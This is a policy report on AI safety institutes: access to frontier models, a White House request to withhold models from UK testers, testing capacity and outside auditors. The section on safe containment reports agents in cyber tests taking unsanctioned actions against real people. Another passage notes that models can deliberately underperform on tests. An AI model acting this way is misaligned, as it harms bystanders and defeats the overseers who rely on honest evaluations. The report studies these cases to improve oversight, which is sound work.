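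Early access has already led to fixes. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the UK institute found more than a dozen flaws that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before launch, according to an article by Marta Granados Hernández for CEPA, a Washington think tank. But even a test before release can come late, because developers often use new models internally first. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak controls on this internal use among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety.

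### Voluntary access agreements

Under a voluntary access agreement, a developer lets an institute test its models without being legally required to. Leading developers first promised this at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The promise was loose, and Computer Weekly noted that by spring 2024 a Commons committee was worried by press reports that the UK institute could not get some models before release.

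Governments have since put more in writing. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the American institute that covered major new models before and after release. Such memoranda record what both sides intend, but courts usually won't enforce them. In May 2026 the US centre announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said the two older memoranda had been updated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Granados Hernández lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the UK institute's partners.

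An agreement has to settle which model versions the company shares and when, what testers may publish, and which risks they may examine. For example, METR's unpaid agreement with Anthropic was to assess AI research skills, so the evaluation did not cover hacking, although Anthropic considered the model's overall hacking abilities the strongest of any it had released.

Companies sign partly because the tests are useful to them. Government testers know things about weapons and cyberattacks that the companies do not, and may find a flaw before a criminal does. The UK institute also hired people from leading laboratories, which Granados Hernández says helped build trust. Cooperation may also postpone legislation. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, though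 he did not rule out a law.

This dependence on goodwill could soften an institute's findings, because its testers will soon need the same company's next model. After a harsh report, the company could send that model a week later than usual or with a lower limit on queries, without refusing access outright. Testers who expect this might drop an awkward subject before anyone objects.

The public evidence is mostly reassuring. The UK institute published a warning about the original Claude Mythos's hacking abilities within a week of the model's unveiling, and it disclosed the July incidents even though they involved two of its main suppliers. OpenAI still let it test a new model, Astra, in early September. But nobody outside the institute can see which tests staff decided not to propose. The government responded mildly when Anthropic did not share Mythos 5.1. The Cabinet Office said the institute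 "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic" (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

Voluntary agreements also scale badly. Officials have to negotiate with each developer, and a company that never signs can release a frontier model that no institute has tested. Testers can download an open-weight model without an agreement, but often only on the day of its release, when the developer can no longer recall it.

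### The White House's request to withhold models

The US government began controlling access to new American models before the autumn of 2026. In June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive, and the company withdrew its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. About two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Anthropic's customers later got their access back, but in July the administration was still deciding which companies could use new models from both developers (Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, 2026).

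Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, but only to American organisations. Jones reports that this was the first model the company had released without submitting it to the UK institute. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22. Trump and Burnham met at the United Nations the same day.

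Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on September 25. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Sean Cairncross heads that office, and the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited him to help manage the US centre.

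A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that the White House was weighing the cybersecurity risks of increasingly capable models at the time. The concern is reasonable, because a model that finds unknown software flaws threatens anyone who has not yet fixed them. But it is a better reason to delay a wide release than to exclude a small group of allied testers, whose findings could help both countries repair their systems.

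The official also said the request was made "because they're American companies", a reason that would apply to every future model. The official added that this had been US policy for every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with the UK institute's test of Astra in early September, unless US agencies had already finished with that model.

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the White House had reversed its decision. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) said that Narayan had lobbied for this behind the scenes and that the institute had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The White House and the two companies in the original report did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Official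 confirmation came the next day, when the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

It is unclear from these accounts whether US agencies still review each model first, and they mention no promise against a second request. Britain seems to have regained access by lobbying, without gaining any right to keep it.

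Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days matches the time between the two newspaper reports, so the real interruption was probably longer. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 for almost six weeks by the time of the reversal. Access in October also came too late to test the models launched on September 22 before their release.

### Depending on another country's government

No British minister stopped the UK institute from testing Mythos 5.1. An institute can be free of its own government and still depend on another, and the legal forms and appointment rules that protect it from ministers would not reduce that dependence. Closeness to ministers probably helped in this case, because Narayan could raise the problem with Washington government to government, which the trustees of a charity could not have done.

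The White House made a request and, as far as public accounts show, issued no legal order. But Anthropic had learned in June how an export-control directive could hurt its business, and OpenAI had seen it happen, so refusing would have been a considerable risk for either company.

Close intelligence ties did not prevent the request either. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the UK institute, told Granados Hernández that its partnership with the US government was "very robust" and based on Britain's place in the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of five English-speaking countries. Institutes in countries with weaker ties to Washington are presumably more exposed.

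A written agreement between the US and UK governments would help somewhat. It could give US agencies a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, after which developers would be free to share a model with the UK institute. A President could still withdraw from the agreement, but would have to do so openly, and until then companies could cite it.

The UK institute could also rely less on early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help build a British industry of AI testing firms and to do more research on subjects such as verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems. These changes would make another interruption in access less damaging, but they would not replace pre-deployment evaluations, because a dangerous model could still reach the public before anyone outside the United States had examined it.

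### The European Union's legal powers

The EU AI Office does not have to rely on developers' goodwill, because the AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models. Those duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission, acting through the office, gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

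The office can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is obeying the law, or if the office needs to investigate an EU-wide risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access through an online connection or other technical means, including source code. The request must state the reasons for it and a deadline. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

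These powers cover most of the access in the table, and they apply to American and Chinese companies that put models on the EU market. They are less useful for testing before release, because the duties mainly concern models already on that market. A company could avoid these duties by not offering a model in Europe, though it can be unclear whether a model is on the market. For example, Mythos 5.1 was at first open only to American organisations, but if Anthropic sold Fable 5.1 in Europe, the office could argue that the two were one model and ask for access without the safeguards.

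During the first year, when it could not impose fines, the office relied on a voluntary code of practice for developers. Signatories promise, among other things, to send the office a report on each model's most serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. By early December 2026 the office had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how firmly it will use them or whether developers will resist.

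### British and American proposals to compel access

British ministers defended the voluntary system for most of 2026. In October 2025 a peer asked whether the government would give the UK institute binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, said existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti told Narayan that Britain approves medicines before sale but has no such regime for AI. He replied that testing by the institute before release, with enforcement by regulators afterwards, was "an appropriate starting position", according to the transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

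The government's position shifted after the White House's request, though it is unclear whether the request caused this. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in mid-October the government proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. On November 18 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory powers over access as a gap. It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release.

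A British law could not fully solve the problem of September 2026. If the British government ordered Anthropic to hand over a model and the US government told it not to, the company would have to disobey one of them, and its headquarters, most of its staff and its main regulator are American. Britain's strongest threat would be to close its market to untested models, but that would not have worked for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not yet offering to British customers. The threat would work better against a company that was reluctant to share a model but had not been told by a foreign government to withhold it.

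The US government has more power over the leading developers but has avoided formally requiring them to share models. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary process in which developers would share models 30 days before a wider release, and the order said the process would not become a licensing regime. Two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* observed that no such process yet existed and that cooperation did not seem very voluntary. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), the administration met technology leaders in August to finalise a security review that would cover only closed models, leaving out those with published weights.

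H.R. 9363, the bill to write the US centre into law, would also keep testing voluntary. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would instead require developers of advanced AI to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deployment. Those that did not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day.

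The informal American arrangement may be the worst for independence. A statute would define who can demand a model, for what purpose, and what right of appeal companies have. When officials instead make requests backed by the threat of export controls, companies have nothing to appeal against, and officials can use access to reward or punish them.

### Whether compulsion would end candid exchange

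The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that the UK institute should not become a regulator, because doing so would threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body. Britain's postponed plan to give the institute a statutory footing followed similar reasoning. The plan aimed to strengthen voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

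The worry is that engineers would volunteer much less to testers who could fine their company. In an informal conversation, an engineer might mention that a model behaved oddly during training, or suggest a tool that would make the model better at a dangerous task. If the testers could impose fines, the company's lawyers would want to approve every answer.

Experience in American aviation supports this argument. In 1975 the FAA, the air safety regulator, set up a scheme for pilots and air traffic controllers to report their own mistakes and near misses. Many did not trust the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no such power, took over collecting the reports and removed the names. The scheme still works this way and has collected more than two million reports.

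But aviation also shows that a body can compel access without being a regulator. The National Transportation Safety Board has no power to punish, but it can subpoena records and inspect wreckage. Manufacturers' engineers routinely join its investigations because they know the aircraft best, and the law bars the use of the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The companies have good reason to cooperate because they want to know why their aircraft crashed, and the board can subpoena anything they would prefer to withhold.

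The analogy with AI testing is imperfect because an airline cannot hide a crash, while a developer may be the only one who knows about a model's odd behaviour. An institute therefore relies more than a crash investigator does on companies coming forward voluntarily. Even so, the argument against making an institute a regulator is mainly an argument against letting it punish companies, and an institute could have a right to see models without that power. The Commons committee likewise treats access to models and the power to halt a release as separate gaps.

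A law could therefore require every developer above a certain threshold to give testers a version of its model with safeguards off, a minimum number of queries and a fixed period before release. Another body, such as a court or an existing regulator, would penalise refusals. The law could also bar regulators from using what staff tell testers in confidence, unless life is in immediate danger. Legislators should leave the technical details to officials, as the Tony Blair Institute suggests. One such detail, which eWeek points out, is whether a testing requirement covers only the underlying model or also an agent with tools and internet access.

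Such a duty would apply to each new developer without negotiation, so it would scale much better than agreements do. Companies could still offer more than the minimum, including early versions and conversations with engineers. Some would probably offer less of this than they do now, but an institute sure of getting the next model could manage with less goodwill.

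## How testing capacity keeps up with demand

An institute with guaranteed access to each new model still has to finish testing it in time. Running the model is often the cheap part of testing. The UK institute spent five months building its hardest test of hacking ability, but a typical run of that test in November 2026 cost $168. Most of the effort goes into work that only specialists can do, and an institute can't hire specialists as quickly as it can add computers.

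### One evaluation from request to report

An evaluation has roughly seven steps. Software can do nearly all the work in some of them and very little in others.

| Step | What happens | What software can do | What needs specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Staff choose the question, the risk and the model version | Very little | Nearly everything |
| Secure set-up | Engineers build an isolated environment and connect the model | Copy an existing environment | Designing a new one and deciding what the model may reach |
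| Running tasks | The model attempts each task several times | Nearly everything | Dealing with faults |
| Elicitation | Staff adjust prompts and tools to get the model's best performance | Try many variations | Working out why the model fails |
| Human comparison | Experts attempt the same tasks | Keep time and records | The attempts themselves |
| Analysis | Staff score the results and read records of what the model did | Most scoring and a first search of the records | Disputed scores and odd behaviour |
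| Sign-off | Senior staff decide whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Check for missing data | The decision |

Zero Energy, the test that took five months to build, is a good example. It is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that an AI agent tries to break into. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team (2026) asked whether a model could, on its own, break into a company network with sound defences and no deliberately planted weakness. The team could not answer this with simpler tests. Many of the institute's older tests were "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model searches a small, self-contained system for a hidden piece of data. One of the institute's researchers explained the limitations of these puzzles in a talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*.

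The set-up took by far the longest. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build the range and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed its design. The institute can reuse the range for later models, so it doesn't have to repeat this work for every test.

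The institute ran the tasks on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra over four days, from November 10 to 13, and the model succeeded in all 12 runs. The median run lasted 15.4 hours, so 12 in a row would have taken nearly eight days, and the team presumably ran several at once. At the median price, all 12 cost about $2,000 in model usage. The earlier GPT-6 Astra was slower and more expensive, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per run. Repeated runs matter because a model may fail a task once and solve it the next time. The institute normally gives each model ten attempts at each task, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary of its first two years of testing.

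A specialist can usually find one more way to improve elicitation, so in practice the work stops at the deadline. One way is to let the model use more tokens (the fragments of text that it reads and writes). AISI allows 2.5 million per task in one set of cyber tests and has allowed up to 100 million in its ranges. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, performance would probably still improve beyond that. Better scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and breaks up its work, can help as much. On a software engineering benchmark in late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40 percent. AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do.

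Testers need a human comparison to interpret a model's score. In 2025 the best models scored about 60 percent on the institute's biology questions, while experts with PhDs scored 38 percent. The institute can reuse the experts' score for every later model. Studies of how a model affects people are much slower. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) mentions one on AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, a study that would be very hard to fit into the days before a launch.

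Analysis is partly automated and partly done by experts. When models write plans for laboratory experiments, the institute uses other AI models to mark the plans from 1 to 10. A mark below 5 means that the plan lacks something essential. To check the marks, scientists tried some of the plans in a real laboratory.

At sign-off, senior staff also decide which caveats to attach to the conclusion. The Zero Energy results needed several, because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) appeared on December 1, 18 days after the testing ended and about two weeks after OpenAI launched the newer model. OpenAI and ministers may well have seen the results sooner, but the public waited several times longer for the write-up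 than the tests had taken.

### Estimating the workload

An institute can estimate its yearly workload by multiplying four numbers:

**specialist hours = models × versions × risk areas × specialist hours per test**

Suppose, as an invented example, that an institute receives 20 models a year in three versions each, tests every version for six kinds of risk, and spends 150 specialist hours on each test. It would need 20 × 3 × 6 × 150 = 54,000 specialist hours a year, or 36 specialists if each has 1,500 hours a year for testing. If the number of models rose by half, to 30, and the number of versions of each rose by a third, to four, the workload would double and the institute would need 72 specialists.

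Testing only one version of each model saves time but risks underestimating what the model can do, as the UK institute's experience with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview suggests. After testing the model, the institute received a newer version, which became the first to complete a range named Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

The hours needed per test can rise even when developers do their job well. Stronger safeguards are good for the public, but they mean the remaining weaknesses take much more work to find. AISI reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get round the safeguards of two models released six months apart. It has found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

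The formula leaves out the time spent building tests, which matters because AI testers have to replace their tests as models improve. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), recalled that Britain's factory inspectorate began in 1833 with just four inspectors for thousands of mills, and called this insufficient to the scale of the challenge. The UK institute is certainly better staffed, but the mill inspectors could at least look for the same abuses year after year.

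### Why a nearly full institute misses deadlines

Even an institute with enough staff for the year's total workload may be late with many tests. A simple queue illustrates this. Let *m* be the number of tests the institute can finish in a month, and *a* the average number of requests that arrive. The average wait before a test starts is then

**(a/m) / (m − a) months.**

With a capacity of 10 tests a month and 8 requests a month, the average wait is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4 months, or about 12 days. With 9.5 requests a month, it is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 months. An increase in requests of less than a fifth makes the wait almost five times as long.

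| Requests a month | Capacity in use | Average wait | Tests that wait over half a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.1 months | 4% |
| 8 | 80% | 0.4 months | 29% |
| 9 | 90% | 0.9 months | 55% |
| 9.5 | 95% | 1.9 months | 74% |

The last column matters most for testing before release, because half a month is roughly the ten business days for which METR could use Mythos 5.1. At 95 percent of capacity, about three-quarters of tests would not have started within that time.

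The wait grows so steeply because an institute cannot save unused time for later. If few requests arrive one week, some testers have nothing to test. If many arrive the next week, the extra ones have to wait, and an institute that is nearly always busy has little spare time to catch up.

The example assumes that requests arrive at random, that test lengths vary at random, and that one team works through all requests in order from a single queue. It also assumes that demand and capacity stay steady for a long time. In practice, rivals often launch models close together, as Anthropic and OpenAI did on September 22, 2026, and these clusters make waits longer. Standard procedures shorten waits, and if every test took the same time, the average wait would halve.

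If the institute is late, a developer may launch its model anyway, so a long queue leads to tests that are shortened, finished late or never run. Too little capacity can also weaken the institute's independence. A government that dislikes a line of research can push it down the institute's list of priorities without forbidding it, by assigning several urgent new tasks and no extra staff.

### How quickly tests become too easy

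By December 2025 the UK institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, or a little over one a month since November 2023. It has tested many more since. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of the few organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The number of models tested is a weak measure of capacity because it does not measure how thoroughly the institute tested each one.

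How quickly models outgrow tests is a better guide to the work ahead. The institute estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its cyber tasks, then finds the longest tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Narayan (2026) rounded this to five months in a statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*.

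This finding is fairly solid for the institute's own tasks. The estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and METR's data on software tasks give a similar estimate of 4.2 months. The finding is weaker evidence about real attacks, because the tasks cover only some of the skills hackers need. The institute also timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

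At this rate, models can handle tasks about five times as long after a year. The institute's test set had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the limit on tokens, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that the institute could no longer calculate how long a task they could handle. AISI now uses the limit partly to keep its measurements possible, although this understates what the models can do.

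In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built a series of harder ranges, and two models solved the hardest, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote that they had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Designers therefore have to make new ranges well beyond what current models can solve. If a range takes five months to build and abilities double every five months, models can manage tasks twice as long by the time it is ready. A range is still useful after the best model solves it. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy at every attempt, so the institute can still use that range to see when other developers' models reach the same level. Open-weight models may take a while to reach it, since AISI found that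 two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed on cyber tasks much like closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Comparing models with humans also takes more expert time as tests get harder. Timing three experts on a 12-hour task takes 36 hours in total. If tasks have to lengthen as fast as models' abilities grow, an equivalent task a year later would take each expert about 63 hours, or about 190 hours in total. At some point an institute will probably have to stop timing people on its longest tasks, and either estimate how long they would take or record only whether a model can do them.

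### What shared tools and automation can save

The UK institute wrote Inspect, a software tool for building and running evaluations, and released it in 2024 for anyone to use and change. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a set of tasks, instructions for how the model should attempt them, and a scoring method. Because these parts are separate, a tester can run an old test on a new model by changing little more than the model's name. Related tools isolate the model from other systems and help testers build cyber tests.

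Governments, companies and academics around the world use these tools, according to Beaumont. They can share tests without rewriting them, and a small institute can start with software that it could not have afforded to write. Inspect also helps protect an institute's independence a little, because outsiders with the same tool and tasks can repeat a published test and may notice if a minister has softened the result.

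People still have to invent the tasks that Inspect runs, however. The institute keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse, and developers could train their models on any tasks it published. Widespread use of Inspect also means that a fault in it could affect many institutes' results at once.

The gain from automation depends on how much of the specialists' work it replaces. If software takes over half the specialist hours in a typical test, the same staff can do at most twice as many tests, however fast the software is. Smaller gains can still greatly shorten waits at an institute that is close to capacity. In the queue example, with 9.5 requests a month, raising capacity from 10 tests a month to 12 cuts the average wait from 1.9 months to about 0.3.

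AI systems can already score answers and search long records for odd behaviour, and they will surely take on more of the work. The danger is that an institute will trust them without checking. An AI judge may have the same blind spots as the model it marks. The institute also found in 2025 that some models could deliberately perform badly when told to, which could lead a fully automated test to miss a dangerous ability. An expert who reads a sample of the records might notice this. The sample should include low scores as well as high ones, because a hidden ability would show up as a low score.

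### Triage by risk

Triage means giving the most time to the models that seem most likely to be dangerous. The light first tests that France's institute recommends are one way to find them. Suppose such a screening test takes 40 specialist hours and a full examination takes 600. Examining 20 models in full would take 12,000 hours. Screening all 20 and examining six in full would take 4,400 hours, almost two-thirds less.

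Past results can inform the choice. If a new open-weight model performs like a closed one that the institute examined six months earlier, testers know roughly what to expect and can concentrate on what differs. This shortcut could fail after a sudden advance. AISI warned that the gap it had measured did not predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An open-weight model also deserves more attention than its score alone would justify, since anyone can download it and remove its safeguards.

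Developers' descriptions are a poor basis for triage. A company may call an update minor, and the newer version of Mythos Preview was nominally the same model. With little extra work, the institute can check its screening by fully examining a few randomly chosen low-priority models each year. If they are more dangerous than the screening suggested, the screening test needs to be improved.

Triage also gives power to whoever does it. A host department that wants to protect a favoured company, or embarrass a foreign one, could move models up or down the list without changing any test results. An institute can guard against this by publishing its criteria, letting the director apply them, and recording every request from ministers to change the order. Ministers should still be able to ask for an urgent test, but there should be a record if it pushes another model off the list.

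### Specialist teams and reserve staff

The UK institute divides its technical work among teams for different risks, such as the one that ran Zero Energy. This makes growth easier because the institute can take on a new risk by adding a team with its own tests, without changing the others. Shared engineers maintain the software and secure computers that all the teams use.

But separate teams also have separate queues, and a cyber specialist with a free week can't shorten the queue for biology. In the earlier example, one team that could finish 10 tests a month and received 8 requests had an average wait of 0.4 months. If the institute splits the same staff and requests equally among five teams, each can finish 2 tests a month and receives 1.6 requests, and the average wait rises to 2 months. Real teams can't pool all their work because the skills differ too much, but they can share tasks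 that don't depend on the subject, such as setting up environments, running tasks and checking records, and train a few people to help in a second field.

Reserve staff are the most direct protection against sudden demand. In the example with 8 requests a month, losing a tenth of capacity to resignations or an emergency raises the average wait from 0.4 months to 0.9. An institute that normally uses about 80 percent of its capacity can handle such a loss much better than one that uses 95 percent. But unused capacity looks like waste to a finance ministry. Researchers can serve as the reserve if they spend quiet weeks building tests and agree in advance to help when several models arrive together.

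The British government has begun to plan for emergencies involving AI, but not for surges in testing. According to Narayan, £115 million will go to two programmes, one on AI and biological security and the other to build the government's ability to respond to incidents with AI agents. Narayan did not tell Parliament how much each would get or how many people would work on them. In October the Cabinet Office said that the institute and the NCSC were working on how to respond to such incidents, which could unfold faster and spread wider than those governments usually handle.

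If the institute's testers are also its emergency team, a serious incident will stop testing just when ministers most want to know what the latest models can do. The institute therefore needs separate reserve staff for emergencies, or at least an agreement on which tests it will postpone.

### Safe containment as a limit on speed

An institute can run only as many tests as it can contain. The UK institute learned this in July 2026, when agents in its cyber tests took the unsanctioned actions described earlier against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was running seven models on a new range and an existing one to compare the two, which is the kind of work an institute has to do to keep its tests hard enough.

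Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. None of the agents broke out of their isolated machines, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on alert members of the public.

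The behaviour began on July 25, but the institute did not notice it until July 28, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Nobody had built monitoring to watch the test as it ran. Once staff noticed the behaviour, they ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and, by its own account, did not review that decision soon enough as models improved.

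In some runs, errors in the test's instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. This only partly explains why agents went beyond their task, since they also did so in runs where they had the information they needed. A few months later, Zero Energy also contained a set-up error. Checking a complicated test takes time, so it is an obvious step to rush when a launch is near.

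The institute stopped all relevant activity while it investigated, and closed off internal access to the most capable models. Staff now have to justify internet access for each evaluation. The institute is also introducing monitors that can flag or block an action as it happens, and checks that each task has a solution within the rules. Narayan told Parliament that existing good practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented this incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic.

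These measures are worth having, but they take up capacity. If extra checks reduce the queue example's capacity from 10 tests a month to 9.5 while requests stay at 9, the average wait rises from 0.9 months to 1.9. Tighter limits can also make a test less realistic. An agent without internet access may lack tools that a human attacker would have, so its score may understate the danger. Engineers can partly fix this by copying the tools an agent is likely to need into the closed environment, but that also takes time.

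An institute under pressure to finish testing before a launch might relax its controls. It would be safer to let the security team stop any run, with a clear rule that neither the testers nor the host department can overrule it to meet a deadline. The government is considering how organisations should report near misses with AI, and any such scheme should cover the institute's own tests. An outside check would also help, and the institute has said it intends to work with METR on an independent review of the July incident.

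## Sharing the work with outside testers

The UK institute already gets some specialist work from outside firms such as SpecterOps, which helped build its hardest cyber test. An institute that relied on such firms much more could test many more models without hiring many more people. But outside testers have their own interests, usually in being hired again, so it matters who chooses them, who pays them and who checks their work.

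| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Who checks the work | What the institute must keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with specialist firms | The institute | The institute | The institute | The question, the secret material and the conclusion |
| Accreditation of private testers | Usually the developer, from an approved list | Usually the developer | The accreditation body | Standards for tests, and staff who can repeat them |
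| Central office with member laboratories | The central office | Government, through grants or the laboratories' own budgets | The central office and other members | Planning, common methods and the final report |
| Division of labour between national institutes | The institutes, by agreement | Each government pays its own institute | Partner institutes | Enough skill to repeat a partner's test, and all work on national secrets |

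### Contracts with specialist firms

Under a contract, the institute decides what it needs and hires a firm to build or run it. Contracts work best for large, one-off jobs such as building a new test. In 2025 the EU AI Office put about €9 million of evaluation work out to tender, in separate lots for different risks. An institute can sign a contract much faster than it can recruit and train a team, and it can let the contract end when the need passes.

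The institute can work alongside the contractor or let it work alone. Joint work takes up staff time, but it lets the institute share secret details with a few cleared people. A contractor working alone needs less supervision but may deliver a test that doesn't measure what the institute wants to know.

Contracts with outside testers do little to make the institute independent of government, because a minister who can cut the institute's budget can also cut its contractors' income. They may also introduce commercial interests, since a firm that tests AI for the government may want AI developers as customers. The institute should ask a firm about such customers before signing a contract. It also has to keep a few staff who could build the tests themselves, or it won't be able to judge the contractors' work.

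### Accreditation of private testers

Accreditation is an authority's formal recognition that a testing organisation is competent and impartial. Accredited testers find their own customers, so their number can grow with demand and the institute doesn't have to pay them. This arrangement could grow the most of the four.

American developers are about to hire outside auditors without any such system. On September 29, 2026, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In early December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

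Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also fails to define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is real. A firm could audit controls it had helped to design, and two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

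*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, which would at least let readers see how thorough an audit was. The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited time, and the highest is continuous checking designed to withstand deception. According to the paper, even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are normal in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. An accreditation body could approve a firm for only the lower levels until the firm showed it could handle the higher ones.

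Accredited testers need access to models as well as skill. The EU's code of practice calls for developers of models that could pose systemic risks to let external evaluators test them free of charge, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Without such a rule, a developer could hire an accredited auditor but give it very little access.

### A central office with member laboratories

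Canada, India and France have built their institutes around existing organisations. Canada's has a small office in the innovation department and started with C$50 million over five years. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, carries out projects the government requests. CIFAR, a research charity, funds researchers at universities and at the country's three main AI institutes to work on topics they propose themselves. The researchers CIFAR funds therefore have more say over their agenda than ministry staff would.

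India uses a "hub and spoke" design, in which the government's IndiaAI Mission is the hub and universities and research bodies apply to take on projects. France went furthest in avoiding a new organisation. Its institute, INESIA, is not a separate legal entity and links four public bodies: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and a unit that provides technical expertise to digital regulators.

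Member laboratories keep their own staff, equipment and legal protections. A minister who wanted to suppress a university's finding couldn't dismiss the academics behind it. But the central office still decides which projects get money, so a laboratory that wants the next grant may avoid awkward subjects.

This design is better at covering many subjects than at working quickly. A round of grants takes months, so it suits research and building tests more than testing in the days before a launch. For urgent work, the central office would need standing agreements with laboratories that have already cleared their staff and set up secure computers.

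### Division of labour between national institutes

National institutes could also save work by relying on one another's test results. If six of them each spend 150 specialist hours testing the same model for the same risk, they use 900 hours to learn roughly what one institute could have learned in 150 and shared with the others.

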